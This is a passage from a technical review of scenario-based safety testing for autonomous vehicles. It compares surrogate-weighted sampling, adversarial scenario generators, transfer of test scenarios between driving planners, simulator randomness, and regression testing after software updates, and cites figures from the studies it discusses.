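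Each scenario in the set is weighted by the total exposure of the scenarios similar to it, and a neural network learns from the surrogates which scenarios are similar. One test of a harmless cut-in can therefore represent a large share of ordinary traffic, and the program places most tests near the boundary where some surrogates crash and others do not.

Li and colleagues tested three simulated vehicles in the cut-in. These are the average errors, as a share of the true crash rate:

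| Crashes per 1,000 cut-ins | 5 scenarios | 10 scenarios | 20 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.97 | 24% | 20% | 13% |
| 1.42 | 42% | 27% | 14% |
| 0.66 | 35% | 31% | 23% |

Twenty cut-ins spread evenly over the ranges gave average errors of 59% to 76%. Twenty sampled according to how often they occur on the road gave errors of almost 200%, because the estimate was usually zero and occasionally far too high. The new method is a clear improvement, but it produces different sets from different starting points, and a tester who uses a single set could get one with an error well above the average. With 20 scenarios, the method's largest errors, excluding the top 1%, were between 31% and 52%.

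The method also limits the error in advance, but only if the vehicle is a mixture of the surrogates. With ten scenarios, the limit was 0.15 crashes per 1,000 cut-ins, and the errors for all 1,000 vehicles that Li and colleagues mixed from the surrogates stayed within it. The three vehicles in the table were not such mixtures, and their average errors with ten scenarios were 0.2 to 0.6 crashes per 1,000 cut-ins, even though the program had chosen that set with some allowance for vehicles outside the mixture. All three used the same driver model as the surrogates, with different settings. A vehicle with a different kind of planner would probably differ more, so the guarantee depends on how well testers can predict the range of vehicles they will test.

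### Whole traffic instead of single scenarios

All these methods take exposure from recordings of human-driven cars and treat it as fixed. Putze and colleagues objected to this in the context of ISO 21448, because a vehicle influences which situations it gets into. A car that lingers in other drivers' blind spots will experience more cut-ins, but the scenarios in a cut-in library start only after the car has made that mistake.

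*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having the vehicle drive whole trips in simulated traffic. The other simulated drivers behave like recorded human drivers and occasionally overlook a nearby car. Liu and colleagues adjusted how often this happens until the types and frequency of crashes matched real statistics. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan crash data.

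The program then applies importance sampling at each moment. For each manoeuvre a nearby car could make, it multiplies the probability of that manoeuvre by the probability that the manoeuvre would end in a crash if a human were driving the vehicle under test. It adds up these products for each car, and the car with the highest total becomes the challenger. The program raises the probability of the challenger's dangerous manoeuvres, while the other cars drive as usual. To weight a trip, it divides the natural probability of what the surrounding cars did at each moment by the probability in the simulation, then multiplies these ratios together.

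This design uses a human driver as the surrogate for every vehicle, so testers need no information about the system. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) fits such traffic to one vehicle. The method combines several surrogates and adjusts their shares based on the vehicle's results, learning only from critical moments in which surrogate and vehicle behave very differently. In overtaking scenarios, it was more efficient than both ordinary simulated traffic and traffic with a fixed surrogate. The paper covers only cases in which speeds, positions and manoeuvres change in fixed steps.

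*Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tries two ways of correcting surrogates, on two simulated games and a simulated walking robot, to find failures rather than estimate a failure rate. One retrains a single surrogate on the test results, and the other adjusts only the weights in a mixture of three surrogates, which takes less data. After 10,000 tests, the adjusted mixture was better at separating failing situations from safe ones, by 40% and 154% in the games and 7% for the robot. However, one of the three surrogates had been trained on the agent under test, so the method only had to identify that surrogate, which a real tester wouldn't have.

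Their experiments also show that a surrogate can get worse at detecting failures when testers stop drawing ordinary situations. Before any adaptation, the robot's surrogate flagged 41% of the failures in a separate set of test data. After 150,000 tests, all chosen by the surrogate, it flagged only 4%. When Yang and colleagues drew a fifth of the tests at random from ordinary situations, it flagged 27%, and when they drew half that way, it flagged 45%. A surrogate that learns only from the failures it already predicts can miss others, and a library built on it would then leave them out.

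Liu and colleagues' traffic has this safeguard too, because the challenger keeps a share of its natural behaviour. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues used this traffic to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's test site. From about 3,500 laps, which took 936 hours of computing, they estimated that Autoware.Universe crashes 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

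They also found weaknesses that nobody had written a scenario for. In a roundabout, Autoware did not slow down for a car pushing in until the car was already in its path, and it crashed several times as a result. A human driver would probably have slowed down earlier, so the surrogate would have rated this manoeuvre as less dangerous than it was for Autoware.

We can't conclude much about efficiency from this result, though. A system that crashes about every 330 miles needs only about 32,000 miles of ordinary simulated driving for an estimate within 20%, while a vehicle as safe as a human driver would need about 32 million. The method is meant for vehicles that safe, and their differences from a human surrogate may follow a quite different pattern.

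Liu and colleagues also simplified the tests by giving Autoware the exact positions of the other cars instead of simulating its cameras and lidars. Crashes that begin with a missed detection therefore could not happen in any of the laps, and no weighting can add them to the estimate.

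## Do scenarios made for one system expose failures in another?

Hauer and colleagues ran each version's worst scenario on the other two versions, but all three versions shared one design. To measure transfer between separately designed systems, engineers would have to build one suite against system A and another against system B, run both suites on both systems, and count the failures. The studies closest to this differ in what they carry over from one system to another.

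Some researchers reuse fixed scenarios, so the second system meets the same cars in the same places at the same times. Others reuse a generator, a program that steers the other cars, and run it again with the new system to produce new scenarios. Training data, scenes paired with a correct response, can also be reused to improve a learned planner. Only reusing fixed scenarios shows directly whether a suite made for one system is a good test of another. Success with a generator shows that its method of attack works on other systems, and success with training data shows that the data can improve other planners.

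### Fifty training scenes for each of two planners

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* crosses two systems with scenarios made for each, but uses the scenarios for training rather than testing. The systems are SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, two published neural networks that turn images from six cameras into a path for the car. In about 96% of their simulated collisions, both networks had detected the other car and still drove into it. The researchers therefore aimed their attacks at the planning rather than the cameras.

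Searching for attacks on the real planner in 50 scenes would have taken about 4,300 hours. The planner needs camera images, rendering one 5.4-second clip takes about 1.4 hours on a graphics processor, and each attack takes some 60 attempts. Instead, the researchers copied each network's planning head, the last part, which chooses the path, and kept its weights unchanged. They added a small network that translates the exact positions of cars and lanes into the signals that the head normally receives from the camera images. This surrogate needs no rendering, and its gradients show which movement of another car would bring the planner closest to a crash. The search took about 30 hours per planner.

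For each attack, a geometric solver then looked for an escape, a path that keeps the car at least 4 metres from the attacker even if it starts to react a second late. The researchers discarded the 15% of attacks that had no escape. They rendered 50 of the remaining scenes per planner as video, mixed them with ordinary driving, and continued each planner's training with the escapes as the correct answers. Finally, they tested the planners in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that rebuilds recorded scenes and puts a stationary, oncoming or crossing car in the way. These are the collision rates, averaged over three training runs:

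| Scenes used for training | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Made against SparseDrive | 12.2% | 30.8% |
| Made against DiffusionDrive | 15.7% | 19.2% |

Each planner improved most with its own scenes. With the other planner's scenes, SparseDrive achieved about 78% of that gain (12.3 of 15.8 percentage points) and DiffusionDrive about 37% (6.7 of 18.3). Three runs is a small sample, and DiffusionDrive's results with its own scenes varied a lot (standard deviation 4.6 points). But every run with a planner's own scenes had a better overall safety score than every run with the other planner's scenes.

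Even these shares overstate how many weaknesses the two planners have in common, because training on almost any emergency with a good escape helps a planner. The researchers also trained DiffusionDrive on scripted scenes, in which a car stands in the way or comes towards it. With escapes from the same solver, its collision rate fell to 30.8%, the same rate it reached with scenes aimed at SparseDrive. Attacks aimed at another planner therefore helped DiffusionDrive no more than scenes aimed at no planner. The researchers did not run this control for SparseDrive. However, scripted scenes with escapes from a different program lowered SparseDrive's collision rate to 17.9%, achieving 64% of the full gain, so much of its 78% may be a general benefit too.

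The search also found mostly cut-ins and hardly any head-on threats against DiffusionDrive, while against SparseDrive it found cut-ins, head-on threats and cars braking hard in front. The mix of types cannot be the whole explanation, since SparseDrive's scenes also include cut-ins and still had little effect on DiffusionDrive. Two planners can both be weak at handling cut-ins but fail in different ones, as P and Q did in the earlier example.

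These results do not measure how many faults the scenes detect. Before the extra training, SparseDrive hit the attacker in 32 of its own 50 scenes and DiffusionDrive in 26 of its own 50, but the researchers do not report how often either planner crashed in the other's scenes. A scene's training value is a poor substitute for that number. A planner can learn from a scene it already survives, because the escape shows it how to keep a larger distance. It can also crash in a scene and learn little from it, and head-on situations remained the hardest category for both planners after training.

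The gain also depends on the example response paired with each scenario. Zeng and colleagues further trained Diffusion Planner, another published planner, on about 1,100 of their generated scenarios. Its failure rate on a set of critical test scenarios was 34.0%, compared with 36.8% after the same training without the generated scenarios. When they kept the attacks but changed the example response so that the car stayed 1.5 seconds behind the attacker, the rate fell to 26.7%, a gain more than three times as large.

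Research on attacks against neural networks in general has also found that attacks made for one model only partly transfer to others. This is only an analogy for driving scenarios, because those attacks typically change a network's input values, such as the pixels of an image, whereas a car that cuts in poses the same physical problem to every planner.

### A generator that attacks whichever planner it meets

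Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, transferred a scenario generator from one system to another. At every step of a simulation, their program scores the threat from each car around the vehicle under test. The highest-scoring car attacks, but the program switches attackers only after another car has had the highest score for five steps in a row. Such switches happened in 12% to 16% of the runs. A diffusion model generates the attacker's acceleration and steering. It was trained further with rewards for closing in on and hitting a vehicle controlled by one particular planner.

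To check whether the planner could have avoided each collision, they replayed the scenario with the attacker's path unchanged and let a reference driver control the speed of the vehicle under test. The reference driver is a formula for careful braking taken from a United Nations regulation. If it avoided the collision, they attributed the collision to the planner. In the original set-up, 88.7% of collisions were attributable to the planner. The same generator, without retraining, reached 87.8% against a simplified version of the planner and 86.0% against CTG, a planner with a different architecture. Three older kinds of generator reached only 7% to 45% on the original planner, so the test does not automatically give a high share.

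It is easy to read these figures as "the generator works almost as well on the other planners", but they are shares of the collisions that occurred. A generator that caused a single collision in a thousand runs would score 100% if the planner was to blame for it. Xiao and colleagues do not report how often the planners collided. They do give the number of attributable collisions, and dividing it by the share gives the total:

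| Planner under test | Attributable share | Attributable collisions | All collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner used in training | 88.7% | 362 | 408 |
| Simplified version | 87.8% | 158 | about 180 |
| CTG | 86.0% | 271 | about 315 |

If all three planners drove the same number of runs, which the paper does not report, the generator found 56% fewer attributable collisions against the simplified planner and 25% fewer against CTG than against the planner it was trained on. The other two planners may be harder to hit, or the generator may have learned behaviour that works best against its training planner. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to train a second generator against CTG and compare the two, as in the experiment with SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive.

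The attacker's reactions during the run also help explain the steady share. Suppose a program moves the attacking car into the lane as soon as the vehicle under test is 15 metres behind it. A planner that keeps its speed gets the cut-in after two seconds. A more cautious planner has slowed by then and is still 20 metres behind, so the program slows the attacker and cuts in later, at a lower speed. The two runs start from the same scene but become different concrete scenarios, each fitted to its planner. This resembles the advice of Hauer and colleagues to keep the logical scenario and search again, except that most of the searching happened in advance, while the generator was learning, so each new planner requires only the test runs.

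Changing the road affected the generator more than changing the planner. The attributable share fell to 76.4% on recordings of Chinese motorways and to 57.5% at a German roundabout. Part of this drop may come from the reference driver used to measure the share, which can brake but not steer, and braking alone often doesn't resolve a conflict at a roundabout.

*One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* also uses a reactive attacker, and compares two planners from the same 25 starting scenes. Without an attacker, the newer planner scored 84.65 on a standard driving benchmark and the older one 80.49. With an attacker that combined cutting in and braking, the newer planner fell to 53.96 and the older one only to 67.29. Their at-fault collision rates were similar, at 26% and 23%, a difference of less than one scene in 25. The newer planner also scored lower on keeping enough time to collision, at 70% against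 87%.

The result is a reason not to judge robustness by ordinary driving, but it can't show that the newer planner is worse in any given cut-in. Each planner influenced what its attacker did next, so the newer one may have faced harder situations. The researchers also chose the 25 scenes by hand and say they cannot rule out an unintended bias.

### The same scenarios for two planners

Fixed scenarios remove that ambiguity. Zeng and colleagues ran the same generated scenarios on the planners Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner, using their published weights and four runs per scenario. The scenarios came from two collections of traffic scenes, nuScenes and CommonRoad. A run counted as a failure if the planner caused a collision or left the road.

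Zeng and colleagues first accepted only scenarios in which the collision could be avoided. A scenario that nobody can survive, like the earlier cut-in at 5 metres, makes every system fail and so "transfers" perfectly. Such scenarios are common in the output of automatic generators. Li and colleagues, in the 2025 paper on the state of test methods, cite a manual analysis of 192 collisions that one tool had produced, of which 151 were the fault of the other vehicles. In all 284 valid scenarios of Zeng and colleagues' main comparison, a car that carried on until the attack was visible and then braked at no more than 2 m/s² avoided the collision.

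The last column of the table follows from the two failure rates. It gives the largest possible share of Flow Planner's failures in which Diffusion Planner could also have failed:

| Scenarios | Number | Flow Planner | Diffusion Planner | Most that could be shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, nuScenes | 100 | 17% | 6% | 35% |
| Mixed, CommonRoad | 100 | 18% | 13% | 72% |
| Hard braking, nuScenes | 64 | 42% | 11% | 26% |
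| Hard braking, CommonRoad | 82 | 57% | 28% | 49% |
| Hard cut-ins, nuScenes | 62 | 58% | 15% | 26% |

In the braking scenarios from nuScenes, for example, Diffusion Planner failed in 11% of the runs and Flow Planner in 42%. Even if Flow Planner also failed in every scenario that broke Diffusion Planner, those scenarios would account for only 11/42, or 26%, of Flow Planner's failures. Diffusion Planner would therefore pass at least about 74% of a suite built from the scenarios that break Flow Planner. The published rates don't show how Flow Planner would do on a suite built from Diffusion Planner's failures. It could fail all of those scenarios or none of them.

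The hard scenarios use a stricter setting of the constant that determines how sharply the vehicle under test has to brake. At the standard setting, Flow Planner failed in 13% of runs on the same 64 braking cases, and Diffusion Planner failed in 8%. The stricter setting more than tripled one planner's failures and hardly affected the other's. Two planners can therefore perform similarly in an easy suite and very differently in a hard one, so a comparison at a single level of difficulty can mislead.

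An average over several scenario types can also hide a planner's weaknesses. In the mixed nuScenes scenarios, the attacks raised Diffusion Planner's failure rate by 5 percentage points overall, but by 20 when a pedestrian or cyclist crossed its path and by 50 when another car turned across it. Only 15 of the 100 scenarios were of these two types, so this is weak evidence at most.

Zeng and colleagues tailored one half of the experiment, the CommonRoad scenarios, to Diffusion Planner by making another car attack the path it had planned. Diffusion Planner still failed less often than Flow Planner in both sets of scenarios, which suggests that this kind of tailoring did not matter much. The comparison favours Diffusion Planner slightly, because the researchers dropped every scene in which its original plan collided or left the road. The attack also used only where the planner intended to drive,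 which is much less informative than how it reacts.

### Eight autopilots and a mistake they share

Li and colleagues tested eight open autopilots on merging, changing lanes, crossing at a yield sign and crossing at traffic lights. Apollo, Autoware and the drivers built into the simulators Carla and LGSVL are modular, with separate programs for perception and planning. InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive are end-to-end neural networks.

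In the first three situations, the vehicle under test has to give way to a car arriving on another road or lane. It can wait, or it can go first if the arriving car is far enough away and there is enough room behind a stationary car further on. The test cases lie around the smallest distances at which going first is still safe, and those distances depend on the vehicle. Suppose two different cars are each tested at a yield sign, where they need to travel 20 metres to clear the junction while another car approaches at 50 km/h. The first accelerates at 3 m/s², clears the junction in 3.7 seconds and can go if the approaching car is at least 51 metres away. The second accelerates at 1.5 m/s², takes 5.2 seconds and needs 72 metres. But the first car leaves the junction at a higher speed, so if both brake at 5 m/s², it needs 12 metres to stop behind a queue on the far side, while the second needs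 6. The same formulas therefore give different concrete scenarios at the limit for each car.

To set these distances, the researchers needed to know how each autopilot brakes and accelerates. For the modular systems, they could derive this from the software. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* that the neural networks contain no such functions, so they measured braking and acceleration in tests. They put an obstacle in front of the moving car and increased the distance until the car stopped in time, and they timed the car as it accelerated on an empty road. InterFuser, Transfuser and LMDrive had the same values because their controllers have the same settings. MILE accelerates faster from a standstill but needs 2.4 metres to stop from 4 m/s, compared with 1.9 metres for the other three.

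After a first round of tests, the program also used the autopilot's observed behaviour, adding test cases in the range where it switched from waiting to going. The study therefore reused a type of scenario and a formula across systems, but fitted the numbers to each system twice, once from its physical data and once from its decisions.

With this fitting, all eight systems showed the same kind of failure. Near the point where waiting and going are both conceivable, they set off when they should have waited, or otherwise broke a safety rule. In merges, every autopilot failed this way, in 0.8% (Apollo) to 31.5% (LGSVL) of the test cases. At the yield sign, seven of them did so in 47.5% to 71.5% of the cases, while LMDrive failed there whatever the distances were. According to the paper's text, all eight systems show the failure in at least two types of situation, but its results list only the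 merge for LMDrive. The percentages partly reflect the method, which adds test cases exactly where this failure occurs.

Other failures occurred only in particular systems. Only Apollo was irrationally overcautious, in 12.7% of the merges. Autoware, MILE and Transfuser did not change lanes at all. Apollo and all four neural networks sometimes passed a hard test but failed an easier one, in which the other cars were further away. The shares were small, between 1.7% and 7.3%, but these failures undermine the common practice of saving test runs by keeping only the hardest scenarios of each type and assuming that a system that passes those will pass the rest. A suite of the hardest cases made for one system would miss these failures in another.

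Li and colleagues also compared their results for the end-to-end systems with those of a more conventional suite, the Carla Leaderboard, a public benchmark that confronts every autopilot with the same ten types of difficult situation. They found large discrepancies and concluded that the Leaderboard is limited in detecting dangers near the critical distances. One of the ten types shows how fixed speeds and distances can keep a scenario from testing what it was designed to test. A car appears 25 metres ahead, drives at a constant 10 m/s and brakes as hard as it can shortly before the next junction. The four neural networks have top speeds of only 4.0 to 6.5 m/s. If the car ahead drives for ten seconds before it brakes, the gap grows to between 60 and 85 metres, and the scenario tests stopping behind a distant stationary car rather than emergency braking. An autopilot driving at 50 km/h (about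 14 m/s) would have closed in on the car instead.

### When the simulator makes two systems look different

A scenario can fail on one system and pass on another because the simulators differ, even if the systems don't. The earlier system Q reacts in 1 second and brakes at 8 m/s², so in the cut-in at 31 metres and 15 m/s it needs 29.1 metres and avoids a collision. A second simulator with a more pessimistic tyre model might limit its braking to 7 m/s², and Q would then need 31.1 metres and collide. An engineer who tested one company's system in the first simulator and another's in the second could easily mistake the simulator's effect for a difference between the companies' systems.

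The same thing can happen within one simulator. Li and colleagues noticed that Carla can produce different sensor data for the same state of the world, so they ran each test case of the end-to-end autopilots five times. In one merge, InterFuser's five runs had four different outcomes: it merged safely, waited safely, drove into the arriving car, and was hit by the arriving car.

This randomness makes transfer look worse than it is. If a system crashes in 20% of its runs of a scenario, two identical copies that each run it once will get different results 32% of the time. If an engineer collects such scenarios in which the first copy crashed, the second will crash in only a fifth of them, even though both copies have the same weaknesses. If the second copy runs each of those scenarios five times, it will crash at least once in 67% of them. To measure transfer, engineers therefore need to know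 how often one system's results vary between runs before they can interpret differences between systems.

Which training scenes work better, tailored or untargeted, can depend on the test environment. In the experiment with SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, the researchers also trained DiffusionDrive on scenes in the style of Challenger, a benchmark whose attackers pass close by without aiming at any planner. On Challenger, which replays a fixed drive whatever the planner decides, this training cut DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.67% to 0.63%, while training on scenes tailored to it cut the rate only to 1.02%. In NeuroNCAP, where the planner's decisions move the car, the untargeted scenes brought no improvement (38.8% against 37.5%), while the tailored ones halved the rate.

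Details of the scene that should not matter can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues report that autopilots can pass a test but fail it when the same arrangement of cars is rotated to face another direction on the map, with all distances and speeds unchanged. This weakness is real but specific to one orientation on one map. If a second autopilot passes the rotated version, that does not show whether it handles merging better.

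Rerunning a failed scenario in a second simulator, with different physics and sensor simulation, helps to sort these cases. If the failure recurs, it probably comes from the driving system. If it doesn't, the driving system may still have a real weakness that only one simulator reproduces, such as a detector that performs poorly in realistic spray, so engineers should investigate before discarding the scenario.

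None of these studies built a suite of fixed scenarios against one complete driving system and then counted how many made a separately designed system fail. Zeng and colleagues come closest, but they tested planners that receive the exact positions of the other cars, and most of their scenarios were not made against either planner. The scenes for SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive would allow such a count, because both planners read the same camera images and the clips already exist. Running each planner on the other's 50 scenes would take 100 runs, or 500 with five repetitions.

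Even that count would reveal little about differences between sensors, because both planners use the same six cameras and the search for attacks assumed that the cameras see everything. The experiments did not test how many of the bends that defeat a narrow radar would also cause problems for a car with a wide radar or a lidar.

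## What can be kept when the system is updated?

Versions of one system have more in common than separately designed systems, and developers reuse scenarios most between versions, as regression tests. Manufacturers now need these tests often because they update cars over the air. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues, 2026) mentions an update that made Jeeps lose drive power and another that often disabled Tesla's Autopilot.

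In ordinary software, engineers save time by assuming that a change affects only nearby code and re-running only the tests that use that code. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that this assumption fails for autonomous systems. A slightly different detection can change the planned path, which changes the car's position a second later and what all its sensors record.

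### Why a pass can mislead

System Q from the earlier cut-in example takes 1 second to react and needs 29.1 metres at a speed difference of 15 m/s, so it collides if another car cuts in 28 metres ahead. Suppose the engineers store this scenario, and the next version passes it. Any of these updates could explain the pass:

- The new version reacts in 0.6 seconds. It needs 23.1 metres and has 4.9 to spare, so the repair works here.
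- The new version still takes 1 second to react, but drives 10 m/s slower on this stretch. It needs only 6.6 metres and has more than 21 to spare. The slow reaction is still there and will cause a collision in a faster cut-in.
- The new version has already moved to another lane, so nobody cuts in. Like the lane change that no longer happens, this run tests nothing about braking.

The new version may also pass by luck, because the simulator's randomness can turn a fail into a pass. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in Carla were potentially unstable in this way.

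### Did the run reach the manoeuvre, and how close was it?

Engineers can tell these cases apart by recording two more things with every result: whether the intended manoeuvre took place, and the smallest margin during it. For the stored cut-in, the results would read as follows:

| Cut-in took place? | Smallest margin | What the pass shows | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | Nothing about braking | Search for values that produce a cut-in |
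| Yes | 21 metres | Little, because the test was too easy | Raise the speed difference or shorten the gap |
| Yes | 4.9 metres | The repair works in this scenario | Keep the test and try similar ones |

Rerunning the old version on the same day also helps. If it no longer collides, the simulator or the scenario file has changed, and the new version's pass doesn't show that the update fixed the problem.

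Researchers in formal verification call a pass vacuous when the situation the requirement covers never occurred. A rule such as "if a car cuts in, keep at least two metres" holds automatically when no car cuts in. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes a tool that checks whether the "if" part ever occurred. In an example model of an automatic gearbox, it did not occur in most of the runs. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) shows how to report vacuous passes by counting the runs that triggered a requirement separately from those that passed it. In 500 simulated tests, one requirement applied 53 times and the robot met it every time. Another applied only if the robot and the person came within 10 centimetres of each other. This never happened, so the second requirement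 was untested even though it also had no failures.

For other software, *Automating System Test Case Classification and Prioritization for Use Case-Driven Testing* (2019) gives rules for sorting old tests before running them. If only an internal step has changed, the old test can run as it is. If the exchange between the system and the outside world has changed, the test counts as obsolete until an engineer checks that its inputs still exercise the scenario. A car's movement is its exchange with the outside world, so nearly every driving update would make every test obsolete under these rules.

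Nobody can be sure beforehand what the vehicle will do, so the check has to come during or after the run, as *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (2021) recommends. The paper also recommends checking because engineers may choose a simple physics model on the expectation that the vehicle will brake. If the vehicle swerves instead, the model may no longer be accurate, and neither a pass nor a fail can be trusted.

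### What old margins predict

Bombarda and colleagues tested whether margins from before an update help to find failures after it. They simulated a cruise control and a lane-keeping system on seven vehicles, from a city car to a pickup, in 22 driving scenarios. This gave 224 tests, which took 59 hours to run, and the original software passed them all. They then made five separate updates, each of which weakened one of the two systems. One limited the cruise control to 10% of its braking force. Of the 133 cruise-control tests, 46 failed after one update and 23 after another. Of the 91 lane-keeping tests, 33, 25 and 7 failed after the other three.

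Running the tests in order of their old margins, smallest first, found these failures earlier than running them in random order. On a scale where 0.5 means the failing tests are spread evenly through the sequence and values near 1 mean they come first, the order by margin scored 0.74 on average and random order scored 0.49. Old results can therefore help find failures in a new version, which weakens the argument of Pretschner and colleagues that re-used tests are no better than random ones. But these updates were crude, and a subtle one might cause failures in tests that had large margins.

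The old margins were less useful after larger changes. When an update halved the following distance and also limited braking, testing in order of old margin took nine tests to find the first failure, while random orders took about three. The researchers also tried running each scenario with only the vehicle that had the smallest old margin and applying its result to the other vehicles. This missed at most 18% of the failures for four of the updates, but 68% for the update that made the lane-keeping system plan less far ahead.

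### Replaying recordings to one module

Developers can also replay what the sensors recorded on an earlier drive and compare the new version's output with the old one's. *Scenario-Based Test Reduction and Prioritization for Multi-Module Autonomous Driving Systems* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) presents a more efficient way to do this for Apollo. Apollo's modules, such as the traffic-light detector and the planner, exchange messages through channels that a recorder can store. To test a new traffic-light detector, engineers feed it the stored images and check whether it reports green for a light that the old version reported as red.

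Most of a recording is repetitive, so the method shortens it. It describes each frame by a list of codes for the objects in it, such as a pedestrian or a round red light. It groups consecutive frames with the same codes into segments and keeps the first 45 frames of each, or roughly three seconds. It then drops any segment whose codes have already appeared and puts the remaining segments with rare objects first.

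The researchers tried this on three simulated drives of 73 to 96 seconds, after inserting errors into the code of four modules. The replays became 34% to 77% shorter and still revealed 98.8% of the faults found with the full recordings. On average, the first fault appeared within the first two segments. The drives were short and the errors were artificial, so the savings on a real fleet's recordings could be quite different.

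The old output serves as the pass criterion. Deng and colleagues counted a fault when more than 10% of the frames differed, because even an unchanged Apollo differed from itself by up to that much. An improvement would therefore count as a fault, and an error that both versions make would go unnoticed. The codes also come from Apollo's detections, so if the old detector missed a pedestrian, the pedestrian has no code and the method may drop that segment as a duplicate.

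Replay suits a detector because the detector's output doesn't change the recorded images, but a planner's output changes what the car would see next. If a new planner brakes at 3 m/s² where the old one kept its speed, the car should be 6 metres further back after two seconds, but the recording still shows the view from the old position. If the engineers move the simulated car but replay the other traffic, a car following 14 metres behind cannot react and drives into it after about three seconds.

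*When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) compares planners before and after further training. Qwen-Drive scored slightly higher after the training when tested on recorded scenes that its decisions could not change. But in tests where its decisions moved the car and other traffic reacted, its score fell from 0.766 to 0.408, its collisions rose from 13 to 57, and it left the road 118 times, up from 28. Another planner, NoRD, kept its gain in these tests, so a good replay result doesn't reliably predict whether a planner will do better or worse when its decisions affect the scene.

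Engineers can reduce the problem by rebuilding a recorded drive as a three-dimensional scene and rendering what the cameras would see from a new position. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *AETHER* and also made the other road users react. They found that replaying the recorded traffic raises the collision rate but undercounts the collisions that the tested vehicle causes. However, the detector in the planner UniAD performed worse on rendered images. It scored 0.380 on real images, 0.265 on images rendered along the recorded path, and 0.242 on images rendered 3 metres to the side. The original recording is therefore still better for testing a new detector.

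### Searching for scenes where two versions differ

Engineers who have both versions can also search for new scenarios in which the versions behave differently. A difference alone doesn't show which version is worse, and there is often no single correct speed to compare them with. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with rules about pairs of runs. For example, adding a pedestrian in front of the car and changing nothing else should make the car drive more slowly. The search looks for scenarios where the two versions differ most in how badly they break such a rule.

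The researchers compared the end-to-end network InterFuser with a copy they had retrained on additional data. In one scenario, they put a pedestrian on a crossing and changed the weather to rain. The original slowed and stopped at a safe distance, while the retrained copy kept its speed and passed close to the pedestrian. With about 500 simulations per search, the researchers' method found an average difference between the versions of 1.55 on their scale, compared with 1.11 for random search and 1.01 for an ordinary genetic algorithm.

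They also re-ran the tests that had raised alarms to filter out those caused by the simulator's randomness, which eliminated 53 of the 412 alarms (about 13%). Another program then summarised the remaining cases as readable rules. For instance, the retrained version did worse when moving slowly with a pedestrian very close on the left, and better when moving slowly in the dark. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) thought the method could support regression testing.

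However, it can't replace the old tests, because a fault that both versions share produces no difference between them. Its scenarios also apply to only one pair of versions, so the next update needs a new search, which took about seven hours in the experiment. The rules about pairs of runs can stay the same.

The scenarios became more realistic when the search started from about 800 situations recorded on InterFuser's own drives and penalised scenarios that strayed far from them. They were 47% closer to the recorded situations, but the search found 34% fewer distinct differences, and those differences were 35% less severe.

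### A family of scenarios around one cause

A stored failure tests one specific situation, and a small change in driving can keep the car from reaching it. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds variants that keep the cause of the failure and change the rest. The study started from Autoware failures that an automatic tool had found by repeatedly altering scenarios. A language model reads each failure's logs and describes the likely cause, such as a car partly blocking the route while the planner fails to slow down. The model then proposes changes to the weather, route or other road users that should keep this conflict. Fixed rules turn each proposal into a scenario file, which is run in a simulator.

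The cause of a failure is distinct from its symptom, which can be a collision, running a red light, leaving the lane or getting stuck. In one example, Autoware originally collided with a car on its route. When the language model was given only the symptom, it generated a variant that made Autoware run a red light instead.

Each variant falls into one of four classes: it is invalid and can't run reliably, it causes no failure, it causes a different failure, or it causes a failure with the same cause. Two doctoral students then reviewed the videos and logs and judged how well each variant had preserved the cause. For 30 failures and six language models, they compared variants based on the cause with variants based only on the scenario and its symptom:

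| Cause of the original failure | Variants based on the cause | Variants based on the symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly preserved | 65 | 53 |
| Partly preserved, or near the boundary of the failure | 34 | 27 |
| Not preserved | 81 | 100 |

Knowing the cause helped only a little. The difference in strictly preserved variants could be chance (p = 0.104), and the difference is statistically significant only when partial cases are included (p = 0.011). For failures involving collisions, the variants based on the cause did slightly worse, with 11% strictly preserved against 15%. The simulator reported a violation in 94 of the 180 variants based on the cause, so counting violations would have overestimated how many reproduced the original fault.

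The method at first produced no strictly preserved variant for nine of the 30 failures. Four more rounds, with feedback from the earlier attempts, produced one for only three of the nine. All nine had more than one symptom, which makes the cause harder to identify.

Cao and colleagues suggest re-running the whole family after an update to see whether the fault persists, weakens or disappears. This is sensible, but they didn't test it on an updated Autoware. The description of the cause could also help engineers detect empty passes. If the cause is a car blocking the route, they can check whether each run of the new version still contained that conflict.

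### What crash reports bring with them

Real crashes are another source of old failures. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, used reports on crashes of automated vehicles from the American road safety agency NHTSA. Of 2,295 crashes, they kept the 235 that had a readable description and in which both vehicles were going straight or turning. They sorted these into 20 groups, had a language model write one scenario for each group, and ran the scenarios with a simple car-following formula as the driver.

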